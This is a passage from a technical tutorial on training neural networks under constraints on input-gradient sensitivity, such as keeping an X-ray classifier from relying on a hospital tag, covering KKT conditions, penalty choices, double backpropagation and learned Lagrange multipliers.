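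- Dual feasibility: $\lambda \ge 0$. Sensitivity never earns a reward.
- Complementary slackness: $\lambda\,(S(\theta) - \varepsilon^2) = 0$. Either the network uses its whole budget or the multiplier is zero.

If ordinary training already gives a network with $S < \varepsilon^2$, the constraint is inactive, and the last condition makes $\lambda = 0$, so the penalty vanishes. A fixed penalty, by contrast, keeps pushing the sensitivity down and raises the loss somewhat, even when the network is well within any limit the developer had in mind.

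The KKT conditions don't hold at every solution. Farina (2025), in *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions*, shows that they do hold under Slater's condition, which requires that the constraints are convex and that some point satisfies them strictly. If the objective is convex too, any point that meets the KKT conditions is optimal. In a linear model, any positive budget satisfies Slater's condition, because a model that ignores the chosen coordinates has $S = 0 < \varepsilon^2$. A budget of zero doesn't, since $S$ can't be negative. Farina's example is to minimise $x$ subject to $x^2 \le 0$. Only $x = 0$ is allowed, so it is the solution, but the derivative of $x^2$ is zero there, and no multiple of zero can balance the objective's slope of 1. The same problem arises when a squared gradient penalty has to make a network ignore the tag completely.

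### The running example, solved

In the two-input example the training error is $(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + w_1^2$, and the masked gradient is just $w_2$. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the constraint is $w_2^2 \le 0.01$, and the Lagrangian is

$$L = (1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + w_1^2 + \lambda\,(w_2^2 - 0.01).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w_1$ to zero gives $w_1 = (1 - w_2)/2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $w_2$ to zero gives $1 - w_1 - w_2 = \lambda w_2$. Substituting the first result into the second,

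$$\frac{1 - w_2}{2} = \lambda w_2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_2 = \frac{1}{1 + 2\lambda}.$$

This holds for any $\lambda$ and any budget. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary solution, $w_2 = 1$, which exceeds the limit. The constraint must therefore be active, so $w_2 = 0.1$, $w_1 = 0.45$ and $\lambda = 4.5$. The earlier formulas then give a training error of $0.9^2/2 = 0.405$, and an error of $0.5 + 0.015 = 0.515$ when $x_2$ is independent of $y$.

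The multiplier should equal the rate at which the best training error falls as the budget grows. The quantity that the constraint limits is $\varepsilon^2$, so write $b = \varepsilon^2$. The best error is then $(1 - \sqrt{b})^2/2$, and

$$-\frac{d}{db}\,\frac{(1-\sqrt b)^2}{2} = \frac{1 - \sqrt b}{2\sqrt b} = \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{2\varepsilon},$$

which is $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$ at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. As a numerical check, raising $b$ from 0.010 to 0.011 lowers the error from 0.4050 to 0.4006, a fall of 0.0044, where the multiplier predicts 0.0045.

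The dual problem gives the same answer. Substituting the best weights for each $\lambda$ into $L$ gives the lower bound $\lambda/(1+2\lambda) - 0.01\lambda$. This is 0.323 at $\lambda = 1$, rises to 0.405 at $\lambda = 4.5$, and falls to 0.288 at $\lambda = 20$. Its slope is $w_2^2 - 0.01$, the amount by which the model exceeds the budget, so the bound peaks where the model exactly meets the budget. Methods that learn the multiplier during training use this slope.

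### Squared and unsquared penalties

The formula $w_2 = 1/(1+2\lambda)$ never reaches zero for any finite $\lambda$, and the returns from increasing $\lambda$ diminish quickly. Reducing $w_2$ from 1 to 0.1 takes $\lambda = 4.5$, and reducing it to 0.01 takes $\lambda = 49.5$.

The constraint $|w_2| \le \varepsilon$ allows exactly the same models as $w_2^2 \le \varepsilon^2$, but it leads to a different penalty, $\mu|w_2|$. With the best $w_1$, the training error is $(1 - w_2)^2/2$, so the problem is to minimise

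$$\frac{(1 - w_2)^2}{2} + \mu\,|w_2|.$$

For $w_2 > 0$, the derivative is $-(1 - w_2) + \mu$, which is zero at $w_2 = 1 - \mu$ if $\mu < 1$. If $\mu \ge 1$, increasing $w_2$ from zero raises the penalty at least as fast as it lowers the error, so the solution is exactly $w_2 = 0$.

| Penalty weight | $w_2$, squared penalty | $w_2$, unsquared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
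| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 49.5 | 0.01 | 0 |

The difference comes from the slope of the penalty near zero. The slope of $\lambda w_2^2$ is $2\lambda w_2$, which shrinks to zero as $w_2$ does, while the marginal benefit of using the shortcut does not. The slope of $\mu|w_2|$ stays at $\mu$ for any positive $w_2$, however small.

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the fall in error per unit of $\varepsilon^2$, and $\mu$ is the fall per unit of $\varepsilon$, so by the chain rule $\mu = 2\varepsilon\lambda$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this gives $\mu = 2 \times 0.1 \times 4.5 = 0.9$, which matches $w_2 = 1 - \mu$. As the budget shrinks to zero, $\lambda$ grows without limit while $\mu$ approaches 1, so the trouble with a zero budget comes from squaring the constraint rather than from the requirement itself.

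For a nonlinear model the developer also has to decide where to take the square root. *Nonparametric sparsity and regularization* (2012) proposes penalties on partial derivatives as a way of selecting variables in nonlinear models. *Structured nonlinear variable selection* (2018) builds on this and measures the model's dependence on input $a$ by

$$\lVert \partial_a f\rVert_{L_2} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_a}\Big|^2},$$

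which is $|w_a|$ for a linear model. The root is outside the average over examples, so this quantity is zero only if the derivative vanishes on essentially every input, and a penalty on it can remove the input from the model altogether. Putting all 900 pixels of a hospital tag under one root, $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g\rVert^2}$, would tend to switch them off together. The relation $\mu = 2\varepsilon\lambda$ applies to this version. If the root goes inside the average instead, as in $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g\rVert$, the penalty can bring the gradient to zero on some images and leave it large on others.

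*Generalized Sparse Additive Models* (2019) reports a related effect in models that add up a separate function of each input. These models are fitted with one penalty on the size of each function and another on a measure such as its roughness. If the second penalty is squared, the model uses either all of the inputs or none, whereas an unsquared penalty lets it keep some and drop the rest.

Exact zeros matter more for choosing variables than for limiting sensitivity. In the running example, $w_2 = 0.01$ raises the error in use only from 0.5 to 0.50015. A developer who can tolerate a small positive budget therefore loses little by squaring the penalty. Squaring also avoids a problem at zero, where the unsquared penalty has no derivative.

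### One multiplier for each example

A single constraint on the average produces a single multiplier, and therefore the same penalty weight on every image. A separate limit at each of $N$ training examples, $\lVert g_\theta(x_i)\rVert^2 \le \varepsilon^2$, produces a separate multiplier for each:

$$L(\theta, \lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \Big[\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \lambda_i\big(\lVert g_\theta(x_i)\rVert^2 - \varepsilon^2\big)\Big].$$

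Complementary slackness now holds example by example, so an image whose gradient is already below the limit carries no penalty at all.

To see how the multipliers can differ, suppose half the data in the running example come from a good scanner, with noise variance 1/9 in $x_1$, and half from a poor one, with variance 1. The model may use different weights for the two scanners. With the best $w_1$, the error is $0.1(1 - w_2)^2$ on the good scanner and $0.5(1 - w_2)^2$ on the poor one. A limit of $|w_2| \le 0.1$ on every image gives a multiplier of 0.9 for the good scanner and 4.5 for the poor one. The penalty has to be five times as strong on the poor scanner's images because using the shortcut reduces the error more when the real measurement is noisier.

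A single limit on the average, $\mathbb{E}[w_2^2] \le 0.01$, gives both scanners a multiplier of about 3.1. The resulting $w_2$ is 0.03 on the good scanner and 0.14 on the poor one. The average meets the limit, but the model relies on the shortcut most for the patients whose images are hardest to read.

If the limit applies to every input that could occur, not just to those in a training set, the list of multipliers becomes a function $\lambda(x)$:

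$$L(f, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda(x)\big(\lVert g(x)\rVert^2 - \varepsilon^2\big)\Big].$$

In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) study such functions for general pointwise constraints, including one on the squared difference between the outputs for an input and an altered copy. They show that, at the optimum, $\lambda(x)$ measures how strongly the best loss depends on the constraint at $x$, relative to the probability of drawing $x$. Rare inputs can therefore need very large multipliers. In their experiment, they trained a classifier to predict whether a team of language-model agents would solve a coding problem, with the constraint that the loss on every example stay below a limit. The problems came from two collections, and examples from the smaller one ended training with the larger multipliers.

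In an extreme case, all the weight falls on one point. Boero and colleagues look for the number $\theta$ that minimises $(\theta - 1)^2$ subject to $\theta \le x$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1. The answer is $\theta = 0$, set entirely by the constraint at $x = 0$. A random sample almost never contains that point, so the estimated minimum is too low, by an amount that depends on how often the data come near zero. The error shrinks like $1/N$ if $x$ is uniformly distributed, but only like $1/\log N$ if values near zero are rare enough. A limit on sensitivity has the same problem if the network relies on the tag most for a type of patient that the training set barely contains.

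Their remedy is to cap every multiplier at some value $\gamma$. They prove that this is the dual of a softer problem in which any example may exceed its limit, with a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of excess. The cap stops training from fully enforcing the limits on the few examples where they are hardest to meet. This may be sensible if those examples have wrong masks, but it is a poor idea if they are the patients from a small hospital.

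If the developer instead fixes the acceptable loss and minimises the largest gradient, Cerviño and colleagues show that the weights $\lambda(x)$ must average to 1. The weights then determine only where the penalty falls, and a separate multiplier on the loss sets the balance between fit and smoothness. They compare this pointwise constraint with a uniform penalty on two interlocking half-moons of points, with one labelled example and 200 unlabelled ones per class. When the moons were close together, the uniform penalty failed to separate them and the pointwise constraint did better. This is a two-dimensional toy problem in which the gradient covers every direction along the data, so it illustrates the mechanism more than it supports any claim about hospital tags.

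### Where the smoothing happens

Krishnan and colleagues analyse how the function $\lambda(x)$ affects the solution. They minimise the expected loss over all functions $f$, not just neural networks, that obey the global limit described earlier, $|\nabla f(x)| \le \varepsilon$ throughout the domain, with no mask. They assume that the domain and the set of possible outputs are convex, that the inputs and outputs are bounded, that the data have a probability density, and that the loss is strictly convex and doesn't change arbitrarily fast. They write the constraint as $\tfrac12(|\nabla f(x)|^2 - \varepsilon^2) \le 0$, where the one half only simplifies the algebra.

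Under these assumptions the problem has exactly one solution $f^*$, and the Lagrangian has exactly one saddle point $(f^*, \lambda^*)$, a pair at which $L$ is lowest in $f$ and highest in $\lambda$. To find the equation that the pair satisfies, change $f$ by a small multiple of some other function $v$. Let $\rho(x)$ be the density of the inputs and $r(x)$ the expected derivative of the loss with respect to the output at $x$. The Lagrangian changes at the rate

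$$\int \rho\, r\, v\,dx + \int \rho\,\lambda\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla v\,dx,$$

which must be zero for every $v$. Integrating the second term by parts moves the derivative from $v$ onto the rest, and what multiplies $v$ then has to vanish everywhere:

$$\frac1\rho\,\nabla\cdot(\rho\,\lambda^*\,\nabla f^*) = r.$$

This is a Poisson equation, the type that describes a steady distribution of heat. The left-hand side is a weighted Laplacian, which for constant $\rho$ and $\lambda$ is proportional to the average of $f$ near $x$ minus $f(x)$. For squared error, the right-hand side is $2(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[y \mid x])$. The output $f(x)$ is therefore pulled towards both the expected label and the outputs at neighbouring inputs. The multiplier $\lambda^*(x)$ sets the strength of the second pull and corresponds to conductivity in the heat problem.

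Where the gradient is below the limit, complementary slackness makes $\lambda^*$ zero, so the left-hand side vanishes and $f^*(x)$ is the best prediction for that input. The constraint therefore smooths the function only where it would otherwise be too steep.

A one-dimensional case shows how this differs from a fixed penalty. Let $x$ be uniform on $[-1, 1]$, let the expected label jump from 0 to 1 at $x = 0$, and let the slope be at most 1. The constrained solution under squared error is 0 up to $x = -0.5$, rises in a straight line to 1 at $x = 0.5$, and stays there. Solving the equation gives $\lambda^*(x) = (0.5 - |x|)^2$ on the ramp and zero elsewhere. If $\lambda^*(x)$ is replaced with a constant weight just large enough to bring the steepest slope down to 1, the solution differs from the expected label at every point, including where the constrained solution matches it exactly. At $x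 = -1$, for example, the output is about 0.12 instead of 0.

Krishnan and colleagues solve the problem numerically on a graph. For handwritten digits, they chose 5,000 representative images, linked each to its five nearest neighbours, and limited how much the output could differ across each link. The constraint was active for limits below 175 and inactive above, and test accuracy rose as the limit loosened. The guarantee covers only the graph, although they describe the scheme as provably robust. A new image receives the output of the nearest representative, so the output jumps wherever the nearest representative changes. The model is also a table of values, one for each representative image, not a neural network.

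The same derivation works with the masked gradient. The equation becomes

$$\frac1\rho\,\nabla\cdot\big(\rho\,\lambda^*\,(m\odot\nabla f^*)\big) = r,$$

and the smoothing now runs only along the chosen coordinates. It evens out the predictions for X-rays that differ in their tags and never mixes those of patients with different lungs. Since nothing flows out through the boundary, integrating the equation over the chosen coordinates makes the left-hand side zero. For squared error this means that, among inputs with the same relevant coordinates, the average prediction equals the average label, whatever the budget. The running example shows the same property. The best linear guess of $x_2$ from $x_1$ is $x_1/2$, so the average output for a given $x_1$ is $0.45x_1 + 0.1 \times x_1/2 = 0.5x_1$, the same as in the model without the shortcut. The averages here are over the training data, and the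 property is lost once the tags have a different distribution.

The assumptions also fit a real tag poorly, because it is either present or absent. It has no density, and there are no intermediate values to smooth over. This is another reason to directly limit the difference between the outputs with and without the tag.

### Convex in functions, not in weights

The uniqueness result depends on the problem being convex in $f$. If two functions both satisfy the limit, the gradient of their average is the average of their gradients, so by the triangle inequality its size is also at most $\varepsilon$. If the loss is convex, the averaged function's loss is at most the average of the two functions' losses. The same argument applies to the masked constraint, because masking is linear.

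Averaging the weights of two networks, though, doesn't average their outputs. Suppose a network with one hidden unit depends on the tag $x_2$ through $ab\,x_2$, where $a$ and $b$ are weights in successive layers. Setting $(a, b)$ to $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$ gives a sensitivity of zero, but their average, $(0.5, 0.5)$, gives 0.25, which exceeds a budget of 0.1. Averaging can also raise the loss. If the right answer is $x_2$ itself, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ are both perfect, but their average, $(0, 0)$, always outputs zero.

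If the problem isn't convex in the weights, a set of weights can satisfy the KKT conditions without being optimal, and there may be no fixed penalty whose minimum is the constrained solution. Boero and colleagues show that the gap between the constrained optimum and the best dual bound is still small if the class of networks can closely approximate any mixture of its members, as sufficiently wide networks can. When the constraint limits gradients, the approximation has to match the gradients as well as the outputs, and Cerviño and colleagues assume that it does. They also assume that the gradients vary smoothly from one network to another, which holds for smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent.

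## How is the network trained, and should the penalty weight be fixed or learned?

When the multiplier is fixed, training minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the masked input gradient. Gradient descent on this sum requires double backpropagation because the penalty already contains a derivative.

### One step of double backpropagation

A training step on a batch of X-rays goes like this:

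1. Run the network forward to get the outputs $f_\theta(x)$ and the loss.
2. Run a backward pass from the outputs to the pixels, which gives $\nabla_x f_\theta(x)$, and record the operations of this pass too.
3. Multiply the input gradient by the mask, square the entries, add them up, multiply by $\lambda$ and add the result to the loss.
4. Run a second backward pass from this total to the weights, through everything recorded so far.
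5. Move the weights a small step against the resulting gradient.

The recording in step 2 is easy to forget, because ordinary training doesn't need it. Without it, the software treats the input gradient as a constant, so the penalty appears in the reported loss but has no effect on the weights.

A network with one hidden unit illustrates the second backward pass. Let $f(x) = a\tanh(z)$ with $z = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, where $x_2$ is the chosen coordinate. The first backward pass gives $g = a\,b_2\,(1 - \tanh^2 z)$. At $a = 1$, $b_1 = b_2 = 0.5$ and $x = (1, 1)$, this is 0.21, so the squared gradient is 0.044. The second pass differentiates the squared gradient with respect to the weights, giving 0.088 for $a$, 0.042 for $b_2$ and −0.134 for $b_1$. Gradient descent on this penalty therefore shrinks $a$ and $b_2$, as intended, but the largest change is an increase in $b_1$, the weight on the relevant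 coordinate. A larger $b_1$ moves the unit towards the flat part of the tanh curve, where it responds less to every input.

A ReLU unit, which outputs $\max(0, z)$, has a slope of either 0 or 1. The derivative of that slope is zero wherever it exists, so the second pass changes only the weights along active paths and gives no signal about which units to switch on or off.

Double backpropagation also takes more time and memory, because the second backward pass runs through a longer computation than usual and the network has to store the intermediate values of both earlier passes. Finlay and Oberman wrote in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) that the method didn't scale to large networks.

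### Cheaper estimates

Finlay and Oberman replace the second differentiation with a difference between two ordinary evaluations. They apply this to the gradient of the loss over all pixels, but it works in the same way for an output and a mask. One backward pass gives the masked gradient $g$ and its direction $d = g/\lVert g\rVert$. The training step then freezes $d$, moves the image a short distance $h$ along it, and penalises

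$$\left(\frac{f(x + hd) - f(x)}{h}\right)^2 \approx \lVert g\rVert^2.$$

One more ordinary backward pass gives the derivative with respect to the weights. Freezing $d$ does no harm when $h$ is small. Since $\lVert g\rVert = d\cdot g$, a change in the weights could alter the norm through $g$ or through $d$. But $d$ is a unit vector, so to first order it can only change in directions perpendicular to itself. Since $g$ points along $d$, such a change has no first-order effect on the norm.

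To estimate a 1-norm penalty, Finlay and Oberman take the signs of the gradient's entries, divide them by the square root of the number of entries, and use the result as the direction. For a token of 900 pixels, the penalty is then the squared 1-norm divided by 900, so the penalty weight has to compensate for that factor.

Finite differences were about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST (handwritten digits) and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). On ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), training took 32.6 to 33.9 hours with the penalty and 20.3 hours without it. This is an increase of 61 to 67%, somewhat more than the 50% that Finlay and Oberman state in their text. On CIFAR-10, training took two and a half times as long with the penalty as without it, but less than half as long as training on worst-case inputs.

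The approximation error may help. It grows with the function's curvature, so penalising the difference also discourages the output from bending sharply near the training point. How much this helps depends on $h$. On the steep S-shaped curve from the first section, starting with the tag absent, the difference divided by $h$ is about 0.001 for $h = 0.01$ and about 1 for $h = 1$, where the step measures the effect of adding the tag.

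Classifiers with many outputs have a different problem. The Jacobian is the matrix that holds the input gradient of every output, one per row, and its squared Frobenius norm is the sum of all its squared entries. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass per class. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate it from a single pass instead. They draw a random unit vector $v$ with one entry for each of the $C$ classes, differentiate the weighted sum of outputs $v\cdot z$, and use

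$$\lVert J\rVert_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert v\cdot J\rVert^2.$$

With two classes whose gradients are (3, 0) and (0, 4), the squared norm is 9 + 16 = 25. The vector (1, 0) gives an estimate of 2 × 9 = 18 and (0, 1) gives 2 × 16 = 32, which average to the exact value of 25. A single draw is noisy, but the errors largely cancel over a batch. With 100 images per batch and one draw per image, Hoffman and colleagues found that the estimate and the exact calculation led to almost the same test accuracy and Jacobian size. Training took about 1.3 times as long as normal on MNIST and about twice as long in their slowest case.

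*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already reported that a random projection loses no accuracy, and that penalising the Jacobian of the logits works somewhat better than penalising that of the probabilities. If all the logits are penalised together, subtracting the first logit from both doesn't avoid the penalty, because the gradient of their difference then appears in the other row of the Jacobian. A two-class pneumonia detector doesn't need any of this, since one backward pass gives the exact gradient of its margin.

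A group of 2026 papers proposes to avoid the backward pass to the inputs altogether. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) carries a second calculation along with the forward pass, which tracks how each layer's output changes with the original input. If layer $l$ multiplies by a matrix $W_l$ and applies an activation function $\phi$ to the result $z_l$, the chain rule gives

$$J_l = \mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(z_l)\big)\,W_l\,J_{l-1}.$$

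The method, called DREG, adds $\lambda\sum_l \mathbb{E}\,\lVert J_l\rVert_F^2$ to the loss. According to *ChainzRule* (2026), the extra computation is proportional to the number of inputs times the computation in a forward pass, and is substantially less than double backpropagation requires. This may be true for a table with ten columns, but it can't be right for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 50,000 inputs. A mask limits the calculation to the chosen inputs, so an asthma flag needs roughly one extra forward pass and a hospital token roughly 900.

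*DREG* (2026) reports that the layer-wise penalty consistently beat an input-gradient penalty in its own comparison. It argues that a network can have a modest overall gradient while individual layers amplify changes that later layers cancel. This matters if the goal is general stability, but less for a hospital tag, where the requirement concerns the output. The comparison also used a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to all inputs, so it doesn't show how a penalty limited to chosen inputs would perform.

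### A fixed weight and how to choose it

Ross and colleagues used double backpropagation with a fixed penalty weight. Their loss is

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 ,$$

where $n$ runs over examples, $k$ over classes and $d$ over inputs. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability, and $A_{nd}$ is the mask for example $n$. They call the first term "right answers" and the second "right reasons". The third is weight decay, with $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$. In most experiments they set $\lambda_1 = 1000$.

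We can't use validation data, examples held back from training, to choose $\lambda_1$, just as we couldn't use them to choose $\varepsilon$. They contain the same shortcut as the training data, so in the running example validation error is lowest with no penalty.

Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are roughly equal. In their test, accuracy without the shortcut was highest at this setting, and changing the weight by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger weight, the penalty dominated the label loss and the network did no better than guessing.

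The $\lambda$ this rule gives depends on when the developer compares the two terms. Ross and colleagues plot them at the start of training. Suppose both weights in the running example start at 0.1. The error is then 0.65 and the squared gradient is 0.01, so the terms balance at $\lambda = 65$. Training with this $\lambda$ ends with $w_2$ at about 0.008, and the error once the shortcut stops working is almost exactly 0.5, the best possible value. Balancing the terms at the end of training instead gives $\lambda = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, with an error of 0.875 once the shortcut stops working. The result also depends on the starting weights, which nobody chooses with the penalty in mind.

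The weight of 1000 doesn't carry over to other data either. Rescaling pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255 makes the squared penalty 65,025 times smaller, so the weight needs to be about 65 million to have the same effect.

When few examples have masks, it helps to include some of them in every batch. In a toy problem with two equally good rules, Ross and colleagues needed masks for roughly a thousand examples to make the network switch rules. When every batch included examples with masks, 50 masks were enough.

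### Learning the weight: the primal-dual loop

There is one thing that validation data can show even when they contain the shortcut, which is how strongly the network responds to the tag. Measuring this takes the images and the mask, not a working shortcut-free test set. A developer who can state a budget can therefore let training adjust the weight until the network meets it. The loop alternates two updates:

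$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \lambda\,S(\theta)\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda\,(S(\theta) - \varepsilon^2)\big).$$

Here $S$ is the average squared size of the masked gradient, as before, and the two $\eta$ are step sizes. The weight update is the same as with a fixed penalty. The multiplier rises while the network exceeds its budget and falls otherwise, and the maximum keeps it from going negative. Compared with a fixed penalty, the only extra work is storing and updating this one number.

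In the running example, the best shortcut weight for a given multiplier $\lambda$ is $w_2 = 1/(1 + 2\lambda)$, and the budget is $\varepsilon^2 = 0.01$. We start from $\lambda = 0$, find the best weights exactly in each round, and use a step size of 5 for the multiplier.

| Round | $\lambda$ before | Best $w_2$ | $w_2^2 - 0.01$ | $\lambda$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 4.95 |
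| 2 | 4.95 | 0.092 | −0.0016 | 4.94 |

The first update brings $\lambda$ close to the correct value of 4.5, but coming within 0.1 of it takes about 80 more rounds. The network can exceed the budget by as much as 0.99 but can undershoot it by at most 0.01, because $w_2^2$ can't be negative. As a result, $\lambda$ can rise much faster than it can fall. With a step size of 500, the first update would send $\lambda$ to 495, and it would then fall by less than 5 per round. While $\lambda$ is too high, the model stays within budget but fits the training data a little worse than it could.

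### The case for learned multipliers

Ramirez and colleagues argue that developers should stop using fixed penalties whenever they have an explicit target for a constraint. One reason they give is that tuning a penalty weight takes repeated training runs. They trained a small network on MNIST with a penalty on the share of its weights in use, aiming for at most 50%. Starting from one penalty weight that was too small and another that was too large, they needed five more runs to reach 50.5%, within their tolerance of one percentage point. They also say that overshooting such a target hurts performance, but their results give this little support. Training accuracy was 99.97% with 25.3% of the weights in use and 99.99% with 50.5%.

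A second experiment gives better evidence. They fitted a linear classifier to 400 points, half in each class, and required the average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%. They then tried the same range of values as fixed penalty weights and as step sizes for a learned multiplier. Some of the results:

| Value | Fixed weight: average probability | Accuracy | Learned multiplier: average probability | Accuracy |
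|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 59.6% | 96.25% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.50% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 50.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% |

The learned multiplier reached the target for 15 of the 20 step sizes, a range from about 0.002 to 100. Only one fixed weight came close to the target. The multiplier settled at 1.83, but the grid had no fixed weight between 1 and 2.15, so a finer search might well have found a good one. The experiment shows that the useful range of fixed weights can be narrow, but it doesn't rule them out.

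### Where no fixed weight works

For that stronger claim, Ramirez and colleagues use an example from two blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova. In the latest version of their paper, the task is to minimise $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x \le \varepsilon$, with $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. (An earlier version multiplied both functions by $1 + y^2$, which doesn't change the solution because the best $y$ is 0.) Increasing $x$ lowers the objective and raises the constrained quantity, so the solution is the point where $\sin x = \varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this is $x = \pi/6$, where the cosine is 0.87 and the multiplier is 0.58.

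With a fixed weight $c$, we minimise $\cos x + c\sin x$. This function bends downwards over the whole interval, so its minimum is always at an end. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, where the sine is 1 and the constraint is violated. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at $x = 0$, where the constraint holds but the cosine is 1, the worst possible value. At $c = 1$ the two ends tie. Setting $c$ to the correct multiplier, 0.58, doesn't help either. The penalised objective is then 1 at one end and 0.58 at the other, while at the constrained solution it is 1.15, its maximum on the interval.

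Plain primal-dual steps don't solve the problem either. Ramirez and colleagues report that, depending on $\varepsilon$, the values circle around the solution or get stuck at an end of the interval. At $x = \pi/2$ the slope of the sine is zero, so $x$ doesn't move however large the multiplier grows. Near the solution, each weight step moves $x$ away from it, because the solution is a maximum of the Lagrangian in $x$.

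The augmented Lagrangian corrects this by adding a squared penalty on the violation. When the constraint is active, it is

$$L_k = \cos x + \lambda(\sin x - \varepsilon) + \frac{k}{2}(\sin x - \varepsilon)^2.$$

The new term is zero at the solution, so it doesn't move the solution, but it adds upward curvature there. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the ordinary Lagrangian has a second derivative of −1.15 at the solution, and the new term adds $0.75k$. Any $k$ above about 1.5 therefore turns the maximum into a local minimum that gradient descent can find.

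Ramirez and colleagues get the same effect by changing the multiplier update. The usual multiplier is a running total of past violations. Their version, a proportional-integral (PI) controller, adds $k$ times the current violation. Using this sum in the weight step adds $k(\sin x - \varepsilon)\cos x$, the derivative of the squared term above. With $k = 12$, both $x$ and the multiplier reached the correct values within 1,000 iterations at every budget they tried.

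Fixed weights fail on the example, but so does the simplest form of the method that Ramirez and colleagues recommend. A learned multiplier combined with a fixed quadratic penalty works, though it requires choosing another number, $k$.

### How large is the gap for a neural network?

A wide network is far more flexible than the example, which has only one adjustable number, and this difference affects the duality gap. Suppose a model could use $x = 0$ half the time and $x = \pi/2$ the other half. Its average sine would be 0.5, which meets the budget, and its average cosine would be 0.5 instead of 0.87. The dual problem has the same optimum, 0.5. The gap of 0.37 exists only because a single value of $x$ can't combine the two values.

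Chamon and Ribeiro prove that the gap is small for models that can nearly do such mixing. They assume that:

- every loss, including those in the constraints, is bounded, convex in the model's output, and changes by at most $M$ times any change in that output;
- the main loss is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere;
- the networks belong to a convex class of functions, one that contains every average of its members, and for each function in the class some network differs from it by at most $\nu$ on every input;
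- some network satisfies all the constraints with room to spare.

None of this requires the loss to be convex in the weights. The solution to the dual problem then has an expected loss that exceeds the constrained optimum by at most

$$\big(1 + \lVert\lambda^\star\rVert_1\big)\,M\nu$$

plus a sampling error, where $\lVert\lambda^\star\rVert_1$ is the total size of the multipliers for a slightly tightened version of the problem. The limited flexibility of the network costs accuracy but doesn't weaken the constraints, which hold on new data up to the sampling error. Halving that error takes about four times as many examples, the same rate as in training without constraints.

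For example, if $M = 1$ and $\nu = 0.01$, a multiplier of 4.5 allows a gap of 0.055. A multiplier of 49.5, the value in the running example for a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, allows a gap of 0.505, about as large as the error. The guarantee is weakest for the strictest limits. Chamon and Ribeiro also note that the multipliers in the bound are hard to compute and that standard estimates of them are often too loose to be useful.

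Gradient penalties raise a more basic difficulty because the theorem's constraints depend on the network's outputs. Two functions can have nearly equal outputs but very different slopes, like zero and the rapidly oscillating sine wave in the first section. The theorem suits a limit on how much the output changes when one token replaces another, but a limit on the masked gradient requires the further assumption, mentioned earlier, that networks can match gradients as well as outputs.

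The accompanying algorithm finds weights that nearly minimise the Lagrangian, updates the multipliers, and repeats. Chamon and Ribeiro prove that the value of the Lagrangian ends up close to the constrained optimum. But training to near-convergence between multiplier updates takes a lot of compute, so in practice people alternate single steps on the weights and the multipliers, and the proof no longer applies. Chamon and Ribeiro compromise by updating the multipliers once per epoch, a full pass through the data.

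They tested it on census records, training a small network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Without a constraint, reversing the recorded gender changed about 8% of the test predictions. With a separate limit for each person, predictions were insensitive to gender for over 99% of the test set. They acknowledge that removing gender from the records would have been easier, but they count the information in the multipliers as an added benefit. Among the 20% of people with the largest multipliers, a markedly higher share were non-white, born outside the United States, or married. The network had presumably been combining gender with those attributes.

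### What goes wrong in practice

A learned multiplier reacts to violations only after they happen. While the network exceeds its budget, $\lambda$ keeps growing, and by the time the network complies, $\lambda$ may be well above the value it needs. The sensitivity then drops too far, $\lambda$ falls, and the shortcut returns. This oscillation is easy to avoid in the running example. If $w_1$ always takes its best value and all steps are small, the pair $(w_2, \lambda)$ oscillates near the solution only when the multiplier's step size is more than 625 times that of the weights. There is no such formula for a deep network. Ramirez and colleagues concede that oscillation slows training and that applying momentum to the multipliers makes it worse, since momentum makes each update continue part of the previous one. PI controllers and the augmented Lagrangian dampen the oscillation but add another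 setting to tune.

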